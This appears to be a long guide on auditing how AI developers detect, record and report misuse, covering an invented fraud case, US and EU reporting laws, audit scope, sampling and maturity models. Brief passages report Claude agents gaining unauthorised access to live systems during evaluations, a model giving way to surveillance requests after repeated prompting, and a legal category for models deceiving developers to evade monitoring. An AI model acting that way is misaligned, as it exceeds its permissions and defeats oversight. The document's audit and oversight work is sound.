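# Auditing AI developers' misuse detection and incident reporting

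## What misuse detection and incident reporting involve, and what an audit checks

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid uses such as fraud, planning violence and developing weapons. Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm, or to break the law or the developer's usage rules. Misuse detection means finding such use among a great deal of ordinary traffic. Incident reporting means recording what happened and telling those outside the company who need to know, such as police, regulators or other developers. An audit of these arrangements is an outside examination of whether the developer does what it claims, and whether doing so has the intended effect.

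Developers publish outlines of how they handle misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detection, review by trained staff, deeper investigation of serious cases, bans, appeals and sometimes a call to the police. Neither describes the internal records these steps produce, which an auditor depends on heavily.

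### An invented fraud case, from flag to correction

Suppose a fraud group opens eleven accounts with a chatbot. Its members pose as investment advisers on dating apps and use the chatbot to write and translate messages that urge people to pay into a fake trading site. Real groups work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police.

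On a Monday, one member asks for a translation of a message that promises guaranteed returns if the recipient pays before a bonus expires. A classifier, a model that scores text for signs of a particular harm, gives the message a fraud score above the developer's threshold. This raises a flag, an automated or human signal that a conversation, account or pattern of use may be misuse. Someone at the company decided where to set the threshold long before the message arrived, so the log should record the threshold in force and the classifier's version along with the score, the time and the text. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether flags fell because there was less fraud or because the threshold was raised.

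Flags also come from people. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites reports of problematic chats, and the company began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic calls its intelligence programme a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. Some frauds give a classifier very little evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that advertised its dating apps as fully human while more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

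In the invented example, a reviewer now reads the flagged message along with the rest of the conversation and the account's recent history. She can dismiss the flag, act on the account at once, or pass it on for investigation. She passes it on, and it becomes a case, meaning a flag or group of linked flags that the developer has opened for human investigation. She should record the time, what she looked at and her reason. Reviewers need to record the same details when they dismiss a flag, because a wrongly dismissed flag never becomes a case, and an auditor who samples only cases will miss it.

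Human review isn't part of every route to a model, so an auditor has to ask about each route separately. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page states that detection on Bedrock, a cloud service that also carries other developers' models, is fully automated and that no human reviews inputs or outputs.

The investigator finds the other ten accounts through a shared payment card and near-identical wording. In two conversations, group members discuss a transfer of 4,000 euros from a man they have been writing to. The investigator has to decide whether the evidence confirms misuse and how serious the misuse is. Here it does, so this is a misuse incident, meaning a case in which investigation confirmed misuse that caused harm or could have caused it. If the developer had closed the accounts before any message reached a target, this would be a near miss, meaning a confirmed attempt at misuse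 that failed or was stopped before harm occurred.

Real investigators often have less evidence than a discussion of a bank transfer. OpenAI could say only that the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, and it could not verify the losses that users mentioned. Such a case still counts as a misuse incident, because messages sent to targets could have caused harm. The investigator's file should set out the evidence that links the accounts and how certain each finding is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes that people who file incident reports mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would suit an internal file.

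These are working definitions, and others define the terms differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require harm that has happened. A fraud group that a developer stops before it causes harm would therefore count as an incident in the database but not under the other two definitions. Rules in older fields also cover near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and international aviation rules, which require investigation of near misses without assigning blame.

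The developer can then warn, restrict or ban the accounts, either at once or after the investigator has mapped the rest of the network. An immediate ban protects the people the fraud group is writing to that day, but it also alerts the group that it needs to move. For each account, the file should record who approved the action, why, and when it was taken, along with any appeal and its outcome. It should also show whether anyone checked for the group's return, because banned users sometimes come back. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to its models, and that the operator was back within days.

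All of this goes into the case register, the developer's internal record of cases, with dates, severity, decisions and actions. Staff should start the entry when the case opens and update it as the case proceeds, since an entry reconstructed after the ban is weaker evidence of what they knew at the time. Separate dates for the first flag, the opening of the case and the ban let an assessor work out how long each step took. The developer also has to decide how to count incidents, and without a written rule it could halve its total by merging cases. Eleven accounts, hundreds of messages and several victims could be one incident or many, and Sidhu and colleagues list where a single incident begins and ends as one of the field's open problems.

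The developer must then decide whether to make a referral, which is a report of a user to the police or another authority, and which authority to tell. For threats of violence, OpenAI says that it contacts the police if a user's conversations point to an imminent and credible danger to other people. Fraud seldom meets that test; in the Cambodian case the company shared indicators with industry partners and relevant authorities. In the invented case the developer sends a national fraud unit the address of the fake trading site, the bank details and the passages about the transfer. TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety workers, notes that when a developer reports a death threat, a list of specific dangerous behaviours is far more useful to police than the fact that the user scored above a threshold. The register should show which criterion the developer applied, who decided,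 and what it sent to whom and when. The debate after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, over OpenAI's handling of a banned user's account, showed why a decision not to refer needs the same entry.

Last, the developer asks why eleven accounts worked side by side until one message triggered the classifier. It finds that the classifier scored messages one at a time and that no tool compared accounts with the same payment card. It then decides what to change, and in this case adds a check that links such accounts. The record should tie the change to the case, name the person responsible for the change, and include the result of a new test on the group's own messages. Published case reports tend to stop before this step. Anthropic writes of one set of surveillance cases that Claude refused a request but gave way on further prompting, that in another case it complied across many sessions, and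 that the company is incorporating the findings into new safeguards. An auditor would ask to see the new safeguards and the results of testing them.

### Misuse and an agent's own actions

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can do harm that no user asked for. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports three cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a third party had left the test environment connected to the internet. The researchers were testing hacking skill and nobody intended a break-in to live systems, so the events fall outside misuse as defined above.

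An incident is misuse if a person intended the harmful or forbidden act, and an agent's own action if no one did, regardless of how much of the work the AI carried out. The dating-app personas ran on their own for two weeks, but this was misuse because the studio had set them up to deceive. If the fraud group had told its agent only to send messages and the agent broke into a bank to find more targets, the file would contain both kinds of event. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour as separate categories of risk.

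Both kinds of incident may still pass through the same channels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers' methods for detecting and interrupting harmful use apply to both misuse and misaligned behaviour by a model. Reporting law can also cover both. California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, requires developers to report certain deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. When an incident results from an agent's own action, however, the developer has no culpable user to ban or refer, and the register needs more detail about the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a database of agent failures with a required field for the mechanism of failure, which general incident databases do not require. An audit of misuse arrangements can therefore check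 whether agent incidents reach the register and the right authority, but assessing whether the agent itself is safe requires a different examination.

### Why outsiders want a check

Only the developer, and sometimes the cloud company that serves its models, can see the traffic. Anthropic writes that AI providers will continue to gain a view of real-world use that even governments lack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that when records of agent failures stay inside the company, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the developer to account, and the developer has poor incentives to share some of what it finds. The same reasoning applies to records of misuse.

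Published incident totals do not show how well a developer detects misuse. The number of incidents a developer reports is roughly the number that occur, times the share it detects, times the share of those it records and reports. Outsiders see only the product. For example, two developers might each report every fraud group they detect. If the first has 1,000 fraud groups on its service and detects 5 per cent of them, it reports 50. If the second has 100 and detects 80 per cent, it reports 80. The first looks safer because it reports fewer, even though it has ten times as many fraud groups and detects a much smaller share of them.

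It is hard for outsiders to know how much automated detection misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, so this figure cannot be used as a miss rate for fraud, and it excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Case studies do not provide a miss rate either. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says that they are not typical misuse.

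### What an audit asks

For each part of the chain, an assessor can check whether the arrangements exist on paper, whether they are in use, and whether they work. In the fraud case, the assessor would first look for a written procedure that tells reviewers when to open a case and when to refer one. To find out whether staff follow it, the assessor would read the notes on a sample of cases and dismissed flags. Neither check reveals how many frauds never raised a flag, so the assessor also needs a test. In a seeded test, for instance, the assessor places an artificial fraud conversation in the system, with the developer's agreement, to see whether anyone detects and handles it.

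A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A company may have an excellent procedure that its reviewers ignore when they have too many flags to handle. Or its reviewers may follow the procedure on every flag they receive, while the classifier misses most fraud in Khmer or Romanian.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They want auditors of leading AI companies to have deep and secure access to non-public information, and they use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can give. A model evaluation is narrower. It might usefully measure how often a chatbot refuses to write a scam message, but a company whose model refuses often may still have nobody reading its misuse flags. The dating-app case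 shows another limit of examining only the model, which stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Investigators had to recognise the operation as fraud.

Public rankings have a different weakness because they usually rely on what companies choose to publish. Sidhu and colleagues compare the published safety frameworks of eleven developers, with marks for practices such as reporting channels and output monitoring, and they warn that the comparison does not reflect the full scope of internal practice. A blank in such a table means that the framework does not mention a practice, but the company may still follow it. A company may also have stopped following a practice that its framework mentions.

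An assessor can make audit findings comparable from one year to the next by using staged maturity scoring, which rates each part of an organisation's arrangements against defined stages. The scale in the following sections is an illustration based on published models of this kind, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. It scores detection, investigation, case records, outside reporting, and learning from cases separately, each at stage 0 (absent or not shown), 1 (ad hoc), 2 (defined), 3 (operating) or 4 (measured and independently tested). Stage 2 corresponds roughly to arrangements on paper, stage 3 to arrangements in use, and stage 4 to arrangements that an outsider has tested to see whether they work. The developer in the invented case might reach stage 3 for investigation but only stage 1 for outside reporting if its message to the fraud unit depended on one employee who happened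 to know whom to call.

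## Choosing what to audit against: laws, codes and the developer's own promises

Before opening any files, an assessor needs a written statement of what the developer should have done, which auditors call a criterion. It should be precise enough that two assessors reading the same records would agree on whether the developer met it. Criteria for misuse detection and reporting can come from reporting laws, codes that developers have signed, and developers' own published policies. The laws carry penalties but cover only a small part of the misuse that a developer usually sees, so most criteria have to come from the policies.

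### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

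- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

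For misuse, the clause on catastrophic risk matters most. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

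The statute does not define "materialization". The natural reading is that the deaths or losses must actually pass the threshold. A wider reading would also include a smaller harm that came from a risk of that size, such as a released pathogen that seriously injured ten people but could have injured thousands. The assessor should record which reading the audit uses and ask which one the developer uses.

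New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match those of SB 53 almost word for word, but the reporting deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois's SB 315, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a deadline of 72 hours from reasonable belief, with reports going to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so the due dates for reporting the same incident can be further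 apart than the lengths of the deadlines suggest.

All three states impose the reporting duty on every frontier developer, but in California and New York the penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The EU AI Act sets a far lower threshold for harm. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.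 The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies may choose to sign, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Signatories send a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other harms. The time runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55, but an assessor can't hold it to the Code's deadlines.

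An older US law, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. Congress extended the duty in 2024 to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. The duty has no minimum level of harm. The section explicitly does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material, so an assessor can use it to set a criterion for reporting but not for detection. Congress wrote it for services that carry or store communications, so the audit file should record which products the developer treats as covered.

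| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger |
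| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
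| US Code, title 18, section 2258A | Online service providers | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |

### Three invented cases

Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several evenings that he is going to shoot people at his former workplace on Friday, and asks how to get past the reception desk. A reviewer reads the conversation on Tuesday.

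None of the rules in the table requires the developer to call the police. Nobody has been hurt yet, so there has been no critical safety incident or serious incident. The 24-hour rule in the state laws applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Even if the man went on to kill sixty people, the state laws would not require a report, because he would have done the shooting himself, and the chatbot would not have helped with a weapon of the listed kinds, acted without human oversight or escaped anyone's control. In Europe, a death to which the chatbot's answers contributed could be reportable afterwards. US law on stored communications allows a provider to disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life, but does not require it to. The decision on Tuesday therefore depends on the developer's own policy.

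In the second case, a criminal gives an AI agent a list of forty mid-sized companies. The agent breaks into their networks, copies files and sends ransom demands. Each company loses $2 million, for a total of $80 million.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks and extortion, but only where the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. If the criminal approved each ransom figure, the developer could argue that there was oversight and that the campaign therefore falls outside the definition, however much the victims lost. If he approved nothing, the $80 million in losses is still less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold, and the developer might count the break-ins as forty separate incidents of $2 million each. If one victim were a hospital and a patient died because its systems were down, the death alone would not make the campaign reportable in California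 either, since an agent that follows its user's instructions is hard to describe as out of control. The death would be reportable under the EU rules, within ten days for a signatory of the Code. Without a death, the developer would have to decide whether $80 million in losses is "serious harm to property", for which the Act gives no figure.

In the third case, a user with laboratory training obtains detailed help with producing a dangerous pathogen. A classifier flags the conversations after two weeks. The developer bans the user, and investigators find no sign that he had started work. This is a very serious near miss, but under the definitions above the developer doesn't have to report it to anyone. Although the model gave the expert-level help that SB 53 describes, the law's clause on catastrophic risk and the EU definition both require harm.

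If the user later released the pathogen and seriously injured sixty people, California's 15-day duty would apply, and so would its 24-hour duty if others were still in danger. If only twenty were injured, whether these duties applied would depend on how the developer reads "materialization". The developer might also argue that the same guidance was in published papers.

A developer may go years without a reportable incident, and a criterion that only requires reporting within 15 days would then give an assessor nothing to test. A better criterion covers how the developer decides whether to report. For every misuse incident above a set severity, the case register should show that someone compared the facts with each reporting definition, how they interpreted it, what they concluded and when. An assessor can apply this criterion to the extortion and pathogen cases even though neither led to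 a report in California.

If a developer has filed reports, the assessor will have to get copies from the developer, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt critical safety incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish only anonymised and aggregated information in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Which audit laws reach misuse detection

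Illinois is the only one of the three states whose law makes developers pay for an outside audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

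The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which deals mainly with the developer's safety framework, a published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor traffic for help with biological weapons, the Illinois auditor can check the monitoring. A promise to look for romance fraud would almost certainly be in a usage policy instead, which is outside the audit's scope.

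The duty to report within 72 hours is in section 15, and on the plain wording the annual audit doesn't cover it. But section 17, on when compliance with federal rules can replace compliance with the Act, suggests otherwise, because it refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" with requirements equivalent to those in the Act. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, takes the audit to cover the framework requirements. Anyone commissioning an Illinois audit who wants reporting included should write it into the contract.

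California took a different course in September 2026, with two laws about auditors. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Act does not require any developer to engage one or to undergo an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a modest reason to take part, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

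SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. That would include procedures for spotting and reporting critical safety incidents under SB 53, but not obviously procedures for spotting and reporting a user who is planning a shooting, since SB 53 doesn't require any.

AB 1405 became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A pre-enactment version, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, defined a covered audit as one conducted under a state statute. The law regulates auditors but leaves what they audit to other laws.

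The White House accord is broader in its terms and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Misuse detection could count as an internal control, but each company will presumably settle that with its auditor. An assessor can ask a signatory for the auditor's terms of engagement and check whether they cover detection, case records and outside reporting.

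Several of these rules may change soon. The most far-reaching proposal is a federal bill dated July 2026, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. A top tier of roughly five companies would have to retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment.

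SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident or the threshold of 50 people and $1 billion, so the three cases above could come out the same way after it. Because the laws are changing this quickly, auditors should state the date and version of every text they use, and judge each case by the rules in force when it happened.

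### Fixing the scope

People use a developer's models through several routes, and the developer can see far more of what users do on some routes than on others. The assessor has to agree with the developer which routes the audit covers before they agree on any criteria. Otherwise, a good result for the developer's own app may be mistaken for a good result across all routes.

In its own apps, the developer can usually see the conversation, the account and its history, and often the payment method. All five areas of the scale apply in full.

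When other companies build a model into their products through a programming interface, the developer sees each company's requests but may know nothing about the people behind them. A single customer may have 100,000 users, and one of them may be planning a crime. The audit criteria for this kind of access should therefore cover whether the developer requires customers to attach an identifier for each user to their requests, whether customers must act on a warning, and how quickly.

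When a cloud company resells access to the developer's model, the cloud company may hold the logs, and there may be no human review, as on Amazon's Bedrock. The assessor should read the contract between the two companies to find out who receives flags, who investigates them, and whether the developer learns of serious cases. If the cloud company won't cooperate, the assessor has to exclude this access route from the audit and state the exclusion prominently in the report.

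Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer does not retain their data. A classifier can still score each message as it passes through, and the developer may be able to keep the score, the time and the account name, but an investigator who later opens the case will have no conversation to read. Auditors can use seeded tests to check detection for these customers, but they need a different standard for judging investigations, such as whether the developer contacts the customer and asks for its logs.

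The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, receives no traffic from it and so cannot flag misuse. It can still take reports from outsiders, record them and learn from them. Its legal duties may also continue. Under SB 53, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it, and a developer must report any critical safety incident pertaining to its frontier models. It would have to report a qualifying incident involving its open model even if it learned of the incident from the news.

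Staff use also belongs on the list. The state reporting forms include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model, and an employee can misuse a model that no customer has access to yet.

For example, a hypothetical developer might handle 50 per cent of its conversations in its own apps, 25 per cent through a programming interface with ordinary logging, 10 per cent through the same interface for customers whose data it doesn't retain, and 15 per cent through a cloud company. It has also released a small open-weight model. An audit of the apps and the logged interface covers 75 per cent of the measurable traffic, but may cover much less of the misuse, because people who intend misuse have a reason to choose unmonitored routes. The audit report should list the excluded routes beside the score, with each route's share of traffic and the reason for leaving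 it out. Giving the open-weight model stage 0 for detection would score a developer that cannot monitor the same as one that could but doesn't. Leaving the model out without saying so would make the developer look better than it should, because it chose to take the risk of releasing the model.

### Turning a promise into a criterion

OpenAI has promised to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This promise is a useful example because it covers the planned shooting, where the reporting laws impose no duty. Auditors can't yet test compliance with it as worded, because it doesn't define "imminent" or "credible" and sets no time limit.

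The assessor starts by saving a dated copy of the policy, then asks for the internal guidance that reviewers use to apply it. Suppose the guidance defines a risk as imminent if the user expects to act within seven days, and as credible if the conversation contains an identifiable target, a stated intention and some sign of preparation. The man with the grudge against his former workplace meets both tests on Tuesday. If no such guidance exists, each reviewer is interpreting the promise in their own way, and the assessor should record the lack of guidance as a finding before going further.

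Next comes the time limit. The assessor might borrow 24 hours from the state laws' rule on imminent danger. Since OpenAI never promised 24 hours, the audit should label the figure as its own benchmark and report late notifications separately from missing ones. The criterion could then read:

> When a case contains evidence that meets the developer's written definition of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the developer notifies a police force with jurisdiction. The benchmark is notification within 24 hours of a reviewer first reading the evidence.

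The pass condition has to specify which cases to sample and how many. The sample has to come from all cases involving threats of violence, including those that staff closed without action, because a sample from the developer's list of police referrals would contain only cases that pass. Two assessors apply the written definition to randomly drawn cases, without seeing what the developer decided, until they have found 59 that meet it. The developer passes if it notified the police in all 59.

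The sample size is 59 because, if the developer failed to notify in 5 per cent of such cases, the chance of finding no failure among 59 random ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A pass therefore gives about 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent. With only 20 cases, a developer with a 5 per cent failure rate would pass 36 per cent of the time. If the developer has fewer than 59 qualifying cases in the year, the assessor should read them all.

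Under a rule that allows no failures, even a good developer that fails in only 1 per cent of cases would have a 45 per cent chance of failing the test. Reading 93 cases and allowing one failure reduces that chance to about 24 per cent with the same 95 per cent confidence, but requires more reading. The assessor has to choose between the two rules before drawing the sample, because deciding to read more cases after finding the first failure would weaken the test.

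A developer could pass this criterion by reporting everyone who mentions a gun, so the assessor also samples police referrals and checks whether each one met the written definition. OpenAI's promise implies this second check, because a threshold for telling the police also limits when the company will hand over private conversations.

Auditing developers against their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 creates the same incentive. It lets California's attorney general seek penalties when a large developer doesn't comply with its own framework, so a lawyer may well advise keeping the framework vague. New York's wording weakens this incentive a little, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A bill introduced in May 2026 would go further and set minimum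 standards for the frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

The audit can apply a common minimum to every developer, drawn from the laws and from what several developers already promise, and then add each developer's own commitments. A company with no published policy on threats of violence would still have to show how it decides whether to call the police. The audit would hold a company that promised to call within an hour to that deadline, but report the result separately so that promising more doesn't lower its score against a rival that promised nothing.

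## Assessment methods from other sectors, and how well they fit AI developers

An assessor who has settled the criteria still needs a method for turning findings into a rating. Organisations in other fields have worked on this for decades, and six of their methods come close enough to misuse detection to be worth borrowing from. They deal with software processes, defence suppliers' cybersecurity, security incident teams, online platforms, banks' controls on money laundering, and aviation safety. How well each would work at an AI developer depends on five questions:

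- Is there a settled list of good practices?
- Can anyone discover the cases that the organisation missed?
- Does an adversary adapt to the controls?
- Does an authority receive reports and give feedback on them?
- How fast do the practices go out of date?

Assessment methods from other sectors mostly fit AI developers poorly. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted that cybersecurity had a US government catalogue of 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families and that AI had no equivalent. The reporting laws passed since then have not created one. Missed fraud usually goes undiscovered, banned users come back with new methods, and authorities will receive too few incident reports to give much feedback. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust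 their models and software and users change their behaviour.

### CMMI and ISO/IEC 33020: whether a process is under control

Capability Maturity Model Integration, or CMMI, grew out of the US defence department's need to judge its software contractors. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon developed it, and the professional body ISACA now runs it. An appraisal covers a company or one of its divisions and ends in a single maturity level: 1 (initial), 2 (managed), 3 (defined), 4 (quantitatively managed) or 5 (optimizing). A division reaches level 3 only if it satisfies every practice area required at that level, so excellent testing can't make up for poor planning. The company hires a certified lead appraiser, whose team may include the company's own staff. The team examines work products, such as plans and test results, from a sample of real projects and interviews the people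 who did the work. The rating lasts three years.

Assessors who use the international standard ISO/IEC 33020 rate one process at a time, giving each a capability level of 0 (incomplete), 1 (performed), 2 (managed), 3 (established), 4 (predictable) or 5 (innovating). Each level above 0 has one or more attributes, and the assessor judges how far the process achieves each: barely or not at all (up to 15 per cent), partially (up to 50), largely (up to 85) or fully. To reach a level, a process must achieve that level's attributes at least largely and those of every lower level fully. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Potential Analysis* (2024), from the German car industry, combines capability levels of this kind with a separate description of the processes to assess.

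Suppose an assessor applies this rule to a developer's process for referring cases. Level 1 requires only that the process achieves its purpose, which here means that serious cases reach the right authority. Level 2 adds planning, monitoring and control of records, and level 3 adds a standard procedure for the whole company. The assessor finds that staff often send cases to the wrong police force and judges that the process achieves 80 per cent of its purpose, which counts as "largely". The process then stays at level 1, even if the company has a detailed manual and monthly statistics. This is useful for avoiding rewarding paperwork, although the percentage is a judgement on which assessors may differ.

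There is some evidence that CMMI's approach improves software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from one company under CMMI's predecessor and found that products from more mature processes had fewer defects. They could measure this because later testing revealed the defects, but no later test counts the frauds that an AI developer never noticed. Even for software, the levels describe how well a company controls its work rather than the quality of its products. A practitioner's guide, *Capability Levels In Depth* (2026), notes that a team at level 0 can produce a good product by accident.

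The larger difficulty is that people who misuse AI change their methods to avoid detection, and software defects don't. A developer could earn a high process level by running the same well-documented search every day, even after fraud groups had switched to wording the search doesn't cover.

Both methods can be extended to cover subjects that the general model lacks. The Software Engineering Institute's *+SAFE* is a safety extension to CMMI's model for product development, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Process assessment — Process assessment model for safety processes* (2025) serves a similar purpose for the ISO standards. Someone could write a similar extension for misuse, but would first have to decide what good misuse detection consists of.

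### CMMC: a fixed list with outside inspectors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's scheme for checking that suppliers protect government information. Suppliers used to vouch for their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not consistently meeting the requirements. The department began writing CMMC into new contracts in November 2025.

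Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the contract sets the supplier's level according to the sensitivity of the information, so suppliers don't move up the levels as they improve. The assessment covers the computer systems that handle that information. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, which the supplier checks itself every year. Level 2 has 110, taken from a list by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Depending on the contract, either the supplier or an accredited outside company assesses compliance every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and government staff do the assessment.

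Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the systems, and they don't accept draft documents as evidence. They divide the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and a supplier meets a requirement only if it meets every objective under it. At level 2, the supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each failed requirement. A supplier with at least 88 points can pass conditionally and has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but it can't postpone most of the heavily weighted ones. A senior official at the supplier must also confirm compliance every year, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case.

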